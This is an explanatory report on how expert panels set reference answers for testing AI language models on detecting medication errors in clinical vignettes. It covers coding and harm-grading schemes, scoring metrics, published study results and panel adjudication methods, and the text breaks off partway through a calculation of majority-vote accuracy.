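# Expert-panel reference standards for clinical vignette evaluations of AI: medication errors, adjudication and inter-rater agreement

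## What is an expert-panel reference standard, and why do medication-error tests need one?

In an expert-panel reference standard, a group of qualified people settles the right answers to a test, and researchers mark results against those answers. In medicine, the panel is usually a handful of clinicians who read a patient's case and record what they decide is wrong. Researchers then compare that decision with the answer given by a diagnostic test, another clinician or a computer program. They now use such panels to test how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read a patient's notes and drug chart and pick out what is wrong with the treatment, as hospital pharmacists do every day.

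The test items are mostly vignettes, which here means written patient cases with a clinical note and a medication list. The model replies in free text, and a fluent, specific reply can still be wrong, so someone has to decide beforehand what a correct reply contains. The reference standard is the procedure that sets these correct answers, or labels. For a medication vignette, it normally produces a reference list of the drug-related problems that the panel says the vignette contains. Panel members often start with different lists, and adjudication is the step that turns these into one label.

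### An invented case

A 78-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and high cholesterol sees her doctor about a chest infection. She takes simvastatin 40 mg at night, metformin 1 g twice a day and omeprazole 20 mg a day, with no recorded reason for the omeprazole. Her eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, is 32 mL/min/1.73 m², which is well below normal. The doctor prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic.

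The clarithromycin is a clear error. It strongly inhibits CYP3A4, an enzyme that helps clear simvastatin from the body. Simvastatin levels therefore rise, which increases the risk of muscle damage, including rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle that can injure the kidneys and is occasionally fatal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prescribing label, *ZOCOR (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, contraindicates taking simvastatin with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors and lists clarithromycin as an example. If the patient cannot avoid the antibiotic, the prescriber should suspend simvastatin during the course. This woman's risk is higher because she is 65 or over and has poor kidney function.

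Metformin, her diabetes drug, is harder to judge. FDA (2016) contraindicates it below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. If eGFR falls below 45 in a patient already taking it, FDA advises assessing the benefits and risks of continuing, but gives no maximum dose. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2016) recommends a maximum of 1,000 mg a day for patients with an eGFR of 30 to 44, and the woman takes twice that.

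Omeprazole is a proton-pump inhibitor, a drug that suppresses stomach acid. The US label, in MedPath's copy, advises the lowest dose and shortest duration appropriate to the condition being treated. Nobody can tell from the note what that condition is. She may not need the drug, or she may once have had a bleeding ulcer that the note leaves out.

### Why no laboratory result settles the matter

When a doctor suspects a tumour, a pathologist can usually examine a piece of it, but other parts of medicine have no such decisive test. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reports that a single, error-free test often does not exist. It describes 81 diagnostic studies that used an expert panel instead, 37% of them in psychiatry and 21% in cardiovascular disease.

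Medication errors belong with these fields, for a slightly different reason. No panel member would dispute the laboratory result in the vignette, an eGFR of 32, but they might dispute whether 2 g of metformin is acceptable at that value. This is a judgement about a decision rather than the state of an organ. Knowing the patient's outcome would not help much either, because many people who take clarithromycin with simvastatin come to no harm even though the prescription was a mistake. The patient in a vignette is also fictional, so there is no outcome to observe.

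Some cases could be marked without a panel. A drug-interaction database would flag the clarithromycin. But for the metformin, a researcher would first have to choose which of two regulators to follow, and for the omeprazole there is no answer to look up. Panels are needed mainly for cases like these last two.

AI researchers commonly call the panel's labels "ground truth", a term from remote sensing, where someone checks an aerial image by visiting the site. There is no equivalent check for the metformin dose. The panel's label is itself a measurement, made by people with particular training who worked from particular guidelines, and another competent panel might have produced a different one. Calling the label "ground truth" implies that a system that disagrees with it must be wrong, when the panel may be wrong instead, or the case may have more than one defensible answer. "Reference standard"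 means only that the researchers marked the system's answers against these labels.

Panels are still worth using, because the considered judgement of experienced pharmacists and physicians is close to what a hospital would act on, and for most of these questions nothing better is available.

### Errors and problems

The panel also needs a definition of medication error, and the two usual ones differ. EMA's *Medication errors* defines it as an unintended failure in the drug treatment process that harms the patient or could do so. This report uses that definition, though EMA (2015) acknowledged that the scientific literature has no standard one. The main American alternative comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention. It defines an error as any preventable event that could harm the patient or result in "inappropriate medication use", as given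 in the *Protocol for the PINCER trial*, a British study of pharmacist-led error reduction. The unexplained omeprazole could qualify under the American definition simply as inappropriate use, whereas under EMA's someone would have to argue that it could harm the patient.

The Pharmaceutical Care Network Europe (PCNE, 2020) defines a drug-related problem as an event or circumstance in drug therapy that interferes, or could interfere, with the health outcome the patient and clinicians want. Many medication studies use its classification for labelling. PCNE treats errors mostly as causes of problems, but an error may cause no problem, and a problem may arise without an error, as when a patient reacts badly to a correctly chosen drug that she has never taken before. In tests labelled medication-error detection, the task is generally to find drug-related problems, and the reference list contains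 those problems.

### Four questions on which experts can differ

PCNE codes the problem, its cause and the planned intervention separately. In *Standardising the Classification of Harm Associated with Medication Errors*, Gates, Baysari and colleagues (2019) add that a panel should confirm that an error occurred, and that harm is at least possibly connected with it, before grading the severity of the harm. Together, these schemes separate four judgements that a phrase like "the experts agreed" combines: whether there is a problem, what kind it is, how harmful it could be, and what somebody should do about it.

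Panel members can easily judge whether the clarithromycin is a problem. But for the metformin, an American member might reason that the prescriber weighed the risks and continued the drug, as the FDA allows. One pharmacist might list the omeprazole as a problem because a drug without an indication is unnecessary treatment, while another might see the missing indication as a gap in the note and leave it off.

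Experts who agree that a problem exists may still code it differently. The clarithromycin fits PCNE's code for an inappropriate combination of drugs, and the omeprazole, if it counts as a problem, fits "no indication for drug". The metformin could be coded as too high a dose, as an inappropriate drug according to guidelines if the panel member thinks she should not take it at all, or as a monitoring failure if the main concern is that nobody has been checking her kidney function. PCNE allows one problem to have several causes, so two experts can choose different codes and both be right.

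The harm from the metformin error is hard to grade. The feared complication is lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that can kill but is very rare. EMA put the reporting rate among metformin users at between 1 and 10 cases per 100,000 patient-years. In one of the studies EMA reviewed, Richy and colleagues followed 77,601 users and found 35 cases, none fatal. The rate was 17 per 100,000 patient-years in users with moderately impaired kidneys and 7.6 in those with normal kidneys, a difference that was not statistically significant. EMA also noted that no randomized trial had tested whether metformin is safe at this level of kidney function. A panel member who focuses on the severity of lactic acidosis will grade the error as more serious than one who focuses on its rarity.

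The grading instructions only partly resolve the difficulty. Gates and colleagues' scale runs from no harm through minor and moderate to serious harm. The panel must assume that the error reached the patient undetected and judge what harm it would be expected to cause regardless of the patient's circumstances, although it may use the patient's clinical status if known. The metformin grade depends on whether the panel uses this woman's clinical status, because two grams a day is an ordinary dose for someone with healthy kidneys and is an error only because of her circumstances. Her chest infection is also relevant, because EMA lists severe infection and respiratory disease among the conditions that raise the risk of lactic acidosis.

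Even the clear error could be fixed well in two ways, by suspending the simvastatin during the antibiotic course or by choosing an antibiotic that does not interact with it. For the metformin, one expert would halve the dose and another would keep the dose unchanged and repeat the kidney test. A third might stop the drug until she recovers, since EMA's *Use of metformin to treat diabetes now expanded* (2016) says patients should pause it briefly if fever or vomiting could dehydrate them. For the omeprazole, the sensible step may be just to ask the prescriber why she takes it.

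Researchers have to decide which of the four answers a reply must get right. Suppose the panel would halve the metformin dose and the model advises stopping the drug. The reply is correct if it only has to recognize that there is a problem, but wrong if it must also recommend the same action as the panel.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose the panel puts all three problems on its reference list, and the researchers mark only whether the system found them. The system reports the clarithromycin interaction and the metformin dose but doesn't mention the omeprazole. It also reports a missing vitamin B12 check and a simvastatin dose too high for the woman's kidneys. These two are unmatched flags, meaning reported problems that are not on the reference list.

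| | Panel lists the problem | Panel does not list it |
|---|---|---|
| **System reports it** | 2 true positives (interaction, metformin dose) | 2 false positives (B12 check, simvastatin dose) |
| **System does not report it** | 1 false negative (omeprazole) | true negatives: no natural count |

A true positive is a problem that appears both in the system's answer and on the reference list. A false positive appears only in the answer, and a false negative only on the list. Three of the usual scores need nothing else:

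- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 2/4 = 0.50. This is the share of reported problems that are on the reference list, which research on diagnostic tests calls positive predictive value.
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67. This is the share of the reference list that the system found, also called sensitivity.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.57. This is the harmonic mean of the two, and it stays low if either one is low.

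The two false positives count equally in these calculations, although they are not equally bad. The simvastatin flag is wrong, because the FDA recommends no dose change in moderate renal impairment. The flag for the missing vitamin B12 check is easier to defend, because metformin is known to lower B12 and some pharmacists would have put the missing check on the list themselves. If the panel had decided that the omeprazole was not a problem, recall would have been 2/2 for the same output.

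Accuracy in its textbook form is the share of all decisions that were correct:

Accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / (true positives + true negatives + false positives + false negatives)

This works when the system answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of 200 prescriptions is safe. A true negative is then a safe prescription that the system passed. When a system lists problems freely, there is no fixed set of questions, so the true negatives cannot be counted. They would include every problem that the patient did not have and the system did not report, such as an allergy or a duplicated drug.

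If a researcher invented a total number of possible problems, the result would depend heavily on that choice. With a total of 20, the system is wrong about three and its accuracy is 85%. PCNE has 38 detailed codes for causes, and checking each of the woman's four drugs against each code gives 152 possibilities, which raises accuracy to 98%. With that total, a system that reported no problems would miss three and also score 98%. Calculating specificity, the share of non-problems that a system correctly leaves alone, requires the same missing total, as does calculating kappa, a measure of agreement between raters corrected for chance.

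Readers have to check what studies of free-text answers mean by accuracy. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 61% and a recall of 0.61. These are the same quantity, because accuracy here is the percentage of the panel's problems that the answers correctly identified.

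## How are medication-error cases written and labelled?

The 61% in that study is the score of hospital pharmacists working with an AI system's notes. Ong and colleagues wrote a set of cases to test whether a language model could find prescribing errors, alone or as a pharmacist's assistant. Their preprint from the previous year, *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2024), describes a smaller version of the same test and includes nearly all of its answer key. Together, the two papers show in fair detail how such cases are created.

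The team adapted 91 error scenarios from their Singapore hospital's records of reported errors and of pharmacy interventions, in which a pharmacist had queried or stopped a prescription. They set these errors in 40 fictional vignettes, each with a clinical note and a prescription, covering 16 specialties. The patients were medically complex. Nineteen of the 40 had diabetes with complications, 16 had moderate to severe kidney disease, and the median patient had 13 medication orders. The 91 errors work out at roughly one for every six orders, which is plausible given that reviews cited by Gates and colleagues put the error rate at 10–20% of orders.

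The panel consisted of physicians and board-certified pharmacists, all with more than ten years' experience in large hospitals. At least one pharmacist and one physician graded every scenario, assigning each error a category and a severity, and a third, independent member adjudicated any disagreement. The main text, the 2024 preprint and its supplement give no figure for how often the first two graders agreed, so it is unclear how many of the 91 errors the third member adjudicated.

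The panel categorised the errors using the PCNE classification and a statement on pharmaceutical care from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists as guides. They rated severity with the Harm Associated with Medication Error Classification (HAMEC), a scale Gates and colleagues published in 2019.

### Coding a problem with the PCNE classification

A panel member who codes a problem with PCNE version 9.1 first marks it as manifest (already affecting the patient) or potential. They then choose one of six problem codes, which fall into three groups: the treatment is not working well enough (P1), the patient suffers or could suffer an adverse drug event (P2), or something else is wrong, such as an unnecessary drug (P3). Next, they select one or more causes from nine groups, which follow the drug from prescribing through dispensing to use at home, and code the planned intervention, which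 can be aimed at the prescriber, the patient or the drug itself. The last two sections record whether the prescriber or patient accepted the intervention and whether it solved the problem. These sections don't apply to vignettes, which have no real prescriber to accept an intervention.

People new to the classification tend to run the problem and the cause together, and PCNE's help text opens by insisting on the difference. With the 78-year-old woman's antibiotic, the problem is that she could suffer muscle damage. The combination of clarithromycin and simvastatin is the cause. Her three problems could be coded like this:

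| | Problem | Cause | Planned intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clarithromycin with simvastatin** | P2.1 Adverse drug event (possibly) occurring | C1.3 Inappropriate combination of drugs | I1.3 Proposed to prescriber; I3.5 Drug paused or stopped |
| **Metformin 2 g a day** | P2.1 Adverse drug event (possibly) occurring | C3.2 Dose of a single active ingredient too high | I1.3 Proposed to prescriber; I3.2 Dosage changed |
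| **Omeprazole, no recorded reason** | P3.1 Unnecessary drug treatment | C1.2 No indication for drug | I1.2 Prescriber asked for information |

All three are potential problems, since nothing in the note shows that she has come to harm. The omeprazole row is the least certain. A panel member who suspects that the note is incomplete could choose P3.2 instead (unclear problem, further clarification needed), although PCNE asks users to keep that code as a last resort.

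For the Singapore panel, Ong and colleagues instead sorted the errors into eight types: adverse drug reaction, allergy, drug interaction, duplication, inappropriate choice, inappropriate dosage regimen, no indication, and omission. This list mixes PCNE's problems with PCNE's causes. An adverse drug reaction happens to a patient, whereas a wrong dosage regimen is a prescriber's action, and one error can be both. In Ong and colleagues' preprint, a patient with acute glaucoma who received hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that can make the condition worse, is listed under "adverse drug reaction", although the entry mentions no reaction. Tramadol at too high a dose for a patient with kidney failure is listed under dosage. A different panel could have swapped these labels without making a mistake. The overlap does not affect the overall score, but it does affect scores broken down by type. The 2025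 paper also gives the number of types as eight in the methods but five in the limitations.

When PCNE tried out version 9.0 of its classification on a set of written cases, the first 50 or so respondents had difficulties, which experts attributed to both the classification and the cases. PCNE revised both, and 158 pharmacists from 12 countries then tried version 9.1. Apparent disagreement between panel members can therefore come from a badly written vignette.

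### Grading harm with HAMEC

HAMEC comes in two versions, one for harm that happened and one for harm that could have happened. Vignettes need the second. It has five levels:

| Level | Potential harm | Care the patient would need |
|---|---|---|
| **0 No harm** | None | No change |
| **1 Minor** | Minor and temporary | Perhaps some monitoring, such as checks of pulse or breathing |
| **2 Moderate** | Minor and temporary | Monitoring plus a small change in care, such as a blood test |
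| **3 Serious** | Major but temporary, or minor but permanent | A high level of care, such as an antidote, and at least one more day of it |
| **4 Severe** | Life-threatening or fatal, or major and permanent | A high level of care, such as an antidote or intensive care, for substantially longer |

Levels 1 and 2 describe the same harm but differ in how much the staff would have to do about it. Gates and colleagues also deliberately left out sample errors. Some earlier tools they reviewed gave examples for each level, and clinicians who disagreed with an example then graded inconsistently.

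Because the panel is instructed to assume that nobody detected the error and that it reached the patient, it grades the error itself and leaves out how good the hospital is at catching it. If the panel graded the likely outcome on a well-run ward instead, it would call a doctor's order for a thousand times the intended dose harmless, because a pharmacist would almost certainly stop it.

The assumption does not specify how likely a harm must be before it counts. The level descriptions refer to what the error had the potential to do, but the panel's instructions are to judge what harm it "would be expected" to do. A careful panel could defend three different grades for the metformin error. If it ignores the woman's clinical status, the grade is 0. If it considers her status and grades the expected harm, the grade is about 2, because she would probably need a blood test and come to no lasting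 harm. If it grades the potential harm instead, the grade is 4, because lactic acidosis can kill.

The other two errors are easier to rate. Level 3 seems reasonable for clarithromycin with simvastatin, because serious muscle damage would put a woman of her age in hospital, though a panel member thinking of fatal rhabdomyolysis could choose 4. The Singapore panel gave only a moderate grade to clarithromycin with atorvastatin, a drug related to simvastatin. The omeprazole error belongs at 0 or 1. In the preprint, an order for both oral and intravenous omeprazole was rated as no harm, and a dose above the maximum for preventing ulcers was rated as minor.

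Of the 91 errors in the 2025 study, the panel graded 29 as capable of serious harm, 48 of moderate harm, 14 of minor harm or none, and none of severe harm (level 4). The list in the 2024 preprint has no severe errors either, and some of its grades are surprising. An order for colchicine, a gout drug that is very toxic in overdose, in milligrams instead of micrograms is graded serious. Potassium chloride injected into a vein over one minute, which can stop the heart, is graded only moderate, the same as a paracetamol dose not reduced for a patient with cirrhosis. Perhaps the panel assumed a nurse would refuse to give the potassium, which panels using HAMEC are supposed to disregard, or perhaps it treated "serious" as the top of the scale. It is also unclear which harm scale the panel used, because the preprint's abstract names the American council's index and the methods section names HAMEC.

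### What counts as a correct answer

In the preprint, Ong and colleagues compared each free-text reply with the reference list. They counted a reply as correct if it named the specific drug and recommended an action that changed the order, and as wrong if it gave only the drug class or pointed out the problem without proposing an action.

For the published study they replaced this with four conditions:

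1. The reply describes a drug-related problem in PCNE's sense.
2. It identifies the medication order that puts the patient at risk.
3. It proposes an appropriate action, judged against a list of acceptable actions adapted from PCNE's intervention codes.
4. Taken as a whole, it poses no clinically significant risk to the patient.

The same reply can get different marks under the two rules. Suppose a model objects to the woman's clarithromycin and suggests erythromycin instead. The reply passes the 2024 rule because it names the drug and recommends a change. But erythromycin also interacts with simvastatin, so the reply would fail the third condition of the 2025 rule and probably the fourth. Conversely, a reply that says to keep the metformin dose and repeat the kidney test within a week fails the 2024 rule because it does not change the order. It would pass the 2025 rule if the list of acceptable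 actions included monitoring.

The stricter rule is closer to what a hospital cares about, but it gives a pharmacist who notices a problem and proposes the wrong remedy the same mark as one who notices nothing. Ong and colleagues report that pharmacists correctly identified 46% of the problems, but the pharmacists may have noticed some of the other 54% and handled them differently from the panel.

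### What the Singapore study found

Ong and colleagues first ran five 2024 models on all 40 vignettes. Accuracy ranged from 16% for Gemini Flash to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tested each model with the hospital's drug monographs and protocols to search. This helped the other four models but not Claude, which scored 49%, so they used Claude without the documents in the next stage.

Six pharmacists then reviewed vignettes with and without Claude's notes. Four had two to five years' experience and two had more than ten. Each reviewed seven or eight vignettes in 90 minutes, waited at least a day, and reviewed a new set in the other condition. This schedule left about 12 minutes for a patient with 13 medication orders.

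| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 as reported in the text | F1 from the precision and recall shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone** | 51% | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| **Pharmacist alone** | 46% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| **Pharmacist with Claude** | 61% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Accuracy equals recall in every row, and the preprint has the same pattern, for example 42.6% and 0.426. Extra flags therefore cannot lower accuracy. A system that raised every conceivable objection to every drug would score close to 100%, and only its precision would show that it was raising too many flags.

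The last two columns disagree for both groups of pharmacists. The paper's abstract gives an F1 of 0.59 for pharmacists with Claude, which matches the formula for a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.61, but the results section gives 0.49. One of these may be a slip, or the team may have calculated F1 for each vignette or each pharmacist and then averaged, which would give a lower result than calculating F1 from the average precision and recall. For example, suppose one vignette has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.33, but the average precision and recall are both 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.6. Both methods are legitimate, but a reader comparing two studies needs to know which method each used.

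Pharmacists found 15 percentage points more of the problems with Claude's notes than without them. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 18 and 21 points, and a test across all three modes (Claude alone, pharmacist alone, both together) gave p = 0.38, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the errors that the panel graded as serious, Claude alone found 52% and pharmacists with Claude found 66%, about one and a half times the rate of pharmacists alone. The notes seem to have made pharmacists worse at finding dosage errors, where their score fell from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and institutions and that Claude had learned from general material. Its advice may have been wrong, or it may have matched practice outside Singapore. These models are now well out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current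 system would score on the same cases.

Claude matched about 46 of the 91 problems with a precision of 0.35, so it must have reported around 130 in total. About 85 of those earned no credit, or roughly two per vignette. Pharmacists working alone were more precise, but nearly half of the problems they reported also earned no credit, even though they were qualified, were familiar with this kind of chart and had the hospital's own guidelines. Some of their uncredited answers were presumably wrong, and some named a listed problem but proposed an unacceptable remedy. Others may have been real problems that were missing from the list.

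In the preprint, three pharmacists with under two years' experience used a system built on GPT-4 to work on 61 errors in 23 vignettes. They scored 54%, and the system alone scored 31%. These scores are not a baseline for the 2025 study, because the cases, the model, the pharmacists' experience and the matching rule all changed. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between 54% and the 2025 study's 61% comes from better AI.

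### Errors that somebody caught

Someone inventing medication errors would probably think of drug interactions first, so real incident reports are a useful source of other kinds of error. In the 2024 list, one patient with an infected leg received clarithromycin instead of clindamycin, and another received cinnarizine, for dizziness, instead of cinacalcet, for overactive parathyroid glands. A third had instructions to put eye drops in the left eye when the right one was infected.

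But an error enters such a database only if someone notices it and thinks it worth recording. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their cases towards errors that reach the threshold for intervention and reporting. The cases exclude errors that every pharmacist overlooked, and probably many small ones that a pharmacist fixed with a phone call. The test therefore measures how well a system finds what pharmacists already find. A model would get no credit for finding a kind of error that pharmacists habitually miss, and reporting it would lower the model's measured precision.

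### Errors that an author planted

The main alternative is to write a sound case and then add an error. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models in Detecting Pediatric Medication*, by Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025), uses this method in 60 short cases about children, written by three pharmacists and three paediatric specialists. Thirty cases contained exactly one error each: 12 wrong doses, eight wrong frequencies and ten wrong drugs. In one, a six-year-old girl with early puberty receives 3.75 mg of triptorelin every six months, when this dose should be repeated at least every 28 days. The other 30 cases were meant to have no errors.

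An error in a case can be labelled because the case's author planted it or because a panel found it. A planted error stays on the list even if every later reader overlooks it, whereas a panel can label only what it notices. Planting is therefore a good way to measure recall, especially for subtle errors that a panel might miss. But the author's key records only one change to the text, so it can't be used to tell whether the case contains other errors unless someone has checked the other drugs too.

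When a test includes error-free cases, each case becomes a yes-or-no question about whether there is an error, and accuracy is the share of all cases answered correctly. Microsoft Copilot, the best of the four systems that Abu-Farha and colleagues tested in August 2025, found 29 of the 30 errors in English and correctly judged 23 of the 30 error-free cases to be error-free, giving a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 77% and an accuracy of 87% (52/60).

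Abu-Farha and colleagues compare their accuracies with the 16% to 51% from Singapore and attribute the gap to the Singapore vignettes having several errors each. That probably explains part of the gap, but the two accuracies measure different things. A program that answered "no error" to everything would score 50% on the paediatric cases and zero on the Singapore ones. It is fairer to compare Copilot's 97% sensitivity with Claude's 51% recall, although the models are still a year apart and the paediatric replies only had to identify and explain the error, not propose an acceptable remedy.

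Singapore's 2024 set also included two error-free cases among its 23. They can reveal false alarms, but are too few to estimate how often a system raises them.

*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automated the planting of medication risks. It drew on a database of 6,725 contraindications and 28,781 drug interactions, built from medical websites. A language model wrote consultations around these risks, and GPT-4 scored them for realism and accuracy, leaving 2,443 cases. The paper describes no clinician panel. Each case ends with a choice of three drugs: one that is irrelevant to the patient's condition, one that would work but carries the planted risk, and one that is supposed to be safe. A drug qualified as safe if it treated the condition and did not share the planted risk. It could still be unsuitable for the patient in some other way, and GPT-4's scoring was the only step that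 could have excluded such a case.

The eight models that Zhao and colleagues tested averaged 28% on the interaction questions, below the 33% expected from blind guessing. This may be entirely because the questions are designed to make the risky drug tempting. But faulty answer keys would also lower scores, and it is hard to distinguish the two explanations without clinicians' labels for at least a sample of the cases.

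### Problems that nobody planted

A case about a sick patient on ten drugs is hard to write without unintended errors. One vignette in the list that Ong and colleagues published in 2024 describes a 71-year-old man with diabetes, dementia and stage 4 chronic kidney disease (an eGFR between 15 and 29). The answer key lists three problems: two overlapping short-acting insulins, no long-acting insulin, and no antibiotic for suspected sepsis. The summary of his prescription also includes a biguanide, and metformin is the only biguanide in common use. The FDA contraindicates metformin below an eGFR of 30, but the answer key does not list the biguanide as a problem.

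There may be a harmless explanation, for instance that the full note says the drug is on hold. If there isn't, a model that flagged the metformin would have been right, but the scoring would have counted this as a false positive. Such an omission is plausible, because the study's description suggests that the panel graded the errors it received and did not search the finished vignettes for more. The team created 61 error scenarios, and the panel's percentages are out of the same 61, just as they are out of 91 in the later study.

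Conversely, one mistake can appear as two entries in the answer key. Another patient in the preprint has a high potassium level and is still receiving a potassium infusion. The key counts this once as an adverse drug reaction and again as an omission, because nobody has treated the high potassium, and grades both as serious. A model that says only "stop the potassium" has therefore found one of two serious errors, but would have found the only one if the key had combined the entries.

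An unplanned problem is more damaging in an error-free case, because the label means that the entire case is sound. For the paediatric study, one specialist in the relevant field reviewed each case, and Abu-Farha and colleagues list queries about 17 of the 60 cases. They changed 12 and left five alone. In one of those five, the reviewer thought that a dose exceeded the maximum of 500 mg, and Abu-Farha and colleagues replied that exceeding it was acceptable. They may well have been right, but they decided the final label themselves, over the objection of the only outside expert who had read the case.

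The paper gives the three cases on which the systems did worst, all labelled "error free". Four systems answered each case in two languages, giving eight responses per case. One case describes a girl with tuberculosis on a four-month course of four drugs, including pyrazinamide, and seven of the eight responses reported an error. In the standard version of this regimen, pyrazinamide stops after eight weeks, but the case doesn't mention stopping it. Another describes a nine-year-old with a Salmonella gut infection who was prescribed azithromycin, and six of the eight responses reported an error. Doctors often leave such infections untreated in otherwise healthy children, although bloody diarrhoea and fever might persuade some to treat. The paper doesn't give the systems' reasons, so the responses may have raised these points or invented a problem. Either way, a pharmacist could have queried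 both prescriptions in good faith.

If three of the 30 cases labelled error-free actually contained an error, a perfect reviewer would flag all three and score a specificity of 90% instead of 100%.

The usual remedy is to combine the two methods. Authors plant errors in each vignette, and then a panel that has not seen the answer key reads it and lists every error it finds. The final list includes all the planted errors, even those the panel missed, plus any others the panel found. If the panel objects to a case meant to be error-free, the authors can rewrite it before any system is tested on it. This takes far more expert time than checking a key, particularly for patients on 13 drugs.

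### Good labels or many labels

Expert time is also the limiting factor in the wider field. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. Most trained conventional software on structured hospital records. Only one used large language models. It gave them 18 invented scenarios with no labels set in advance, and experts judged the replies afterwards.

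The review describes a trade-off between the quality of labels and their number. Hospitals produce many labels in the course of ordinary work. A study from Strasbourg, for example, had over two million records labelled by whether a pharmacist had intervened. But such a label marks a prescription as fine whenever the pharmacist missed the error, and the Singapore cases were filtered in the same way. In an American study that tried to predict which orders doctors would cancel, researchers estimated that only about 70% of the cancelled orders were true errors, give or take ten percentage points. Hêche and colleagues found that expert labelling generally went with smaller datasets. In Malaysia, researchers watched nurses give drugs to newborns in intensive care, and experts labelled the resulting 1,093 observations. One South Korean team, however, had expert labels for 139,411 samples.

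Some of the systems in the review were trained without labels. They flagged unusual prescriptions, which experts then checked. These studies often reported precision above 75%, but they did not systematically measure recall. An expert who checks only the flagged prescriptions can tell how many flags were right, but does not see the errors the software missed. Measuring recall requires a list of errors compiled independently of the system's output, which is the strongest reason for having a panel write one.

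Panel-labelled vignette sets are among the smaller and more expensive in this range. The reference list has 91 errors, so each accounts for about one percentage point of recall. Only 29 are serious, so each of those is more than three points of recall on serious errors. Claude alone found 52% of the serious errors and pharmacists with Claude found 66%, a difference of four errors.

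## Who sits on the panel, and how does it settle disagreement?

The errors a panel lists depend partly on who its members are and how they settle disagreements. If the Singapore panel had left two of those 29 serious errors off its list, Claude's recall on serious errors would have fallen from 52% to 48% if Claude had found both, or risen to 56% if it had missed both.

Diagnostic research shows how researchers usually make these choices. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), reviewed 318 studies from 2012 to 2022 that measured the accuracy of a test or model against an expert panel. In 31% of them the thing under test was software. Most panels were small. Of the 278 studies that gave a number, 29% had one or two experts judging each patient, 55% had three or four, and 16% had five or more. The review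 sorts the panels by how they reached a label:

| Procedure | How the panel reaches a label | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | Members judge alone, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines their answers | 33% |
| **Consensus** | Members discuss every case together | 27% |
| **Staged** | Members judge alone, then discuss only the cases on which they differ | 11% |
| **Tie-breaker** | Two experts judge alone, and another decides where they differ | 8% |
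| **Unclear or not reported** | | 21% |

Bertens and colleagues had found even more variety in the 81 earlier studies they reviewed, with 17 different combinations of first reading, decision and handling of disagreement. Nearly half of the panels of known size had only two members. Only 36% of the studies explained what happened when members disagreed, and 83% left out information needed to repeat the procedure.

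The two reviews differ most on who sat on the panels. Among studies that reported panel members' fields, 61% in the earlier review had panels that mixed several fields, compared with 27% in the later one. This may reflect the kinds of studies each review included rather than a trend. The earlier review, by Bertens and colleagues, included only panels that weighed several kinds of test result, and more than a third of its studies were psychiatric. In the later review, cancer studies were the largest group.

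### Four ways to decide about the metformin

Suppose a hospital pharmacist, a family doctor and a kidney specialist have to decide whether the 78-year-old woman's metformin is a drug-related problem. The pharmacist follows the European dose limit and thinks it is, but the family doctor follows the FDA's advice and disagrees. The kidney specialist sides with the pharmacist, mainly because a chest infection could make the woman's kidneys worse.

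In an independent panel, each member reads the vignette alone and records an answer, and a coordinator counts the votes. Under majority rule, the metformin goes on the reference list by two votes to one. If the rule required unanimity, it would stay off. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* describes such a panel, in which three physicians labelled each infection without seeing one another's answers, to prevent group pressure. Some researchers drop disputed cases, but Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this because a test looks more accurate when only the easy cases remain.

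In a consensus panel, the three members review the vignette together. If the kidney specialist speaks first and calls the dose too high, the family doctor may keep her objection to herself, and the panel will record a unanimous yes. If the family doctor speaks first, she may persuade the pharmacist that the prescriber made a defensible choice. Readers of the labels couldn't tell how close the decision was.

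In a staged panel, the members first answer privately. All three object to the clarithromycin, so it goes on the list without discussion. They then meet to discuss the metformin, and the family doctor explains that she was following American guidance. If the vignette is set in a European hospital, she may well accept the European limit. If she doesn't, the panel needs a fallback rule, such as a vote.

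In a tie-breaker panel, the pharmacist and the family doctor judge the case first. They disagree, so the kidney specialist decides, and the metformin goes on the list. If the pharmacist and the kidney specialist had gone first, they would have agreed, and the family doctor would never have seen the case. The label is the same either way, but only in the first order would the record show that a competent clinician disagreed.

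All of this assumes that someone has asked about the metformin. When members write their own lists of problems, a missing entry is ambiguous. The family doctor may have considered the dose and accepted it, or may have overlooked the eGFR. A coordinator can resolve this by pooling the lists and asking every member to vote yes or no on every entry.

### What a majority gains

For a yes-or-no question with a right answer, it is easy to calculate how much a panel improves on one expert. Suppose that each of three experts is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

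0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five such experts the figure would be 94.2%.

In a tie-breaker panel, the first two experts are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. They differ in the remaining 32% of cases, and the third expert then decides correctly 80% of the time:

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896

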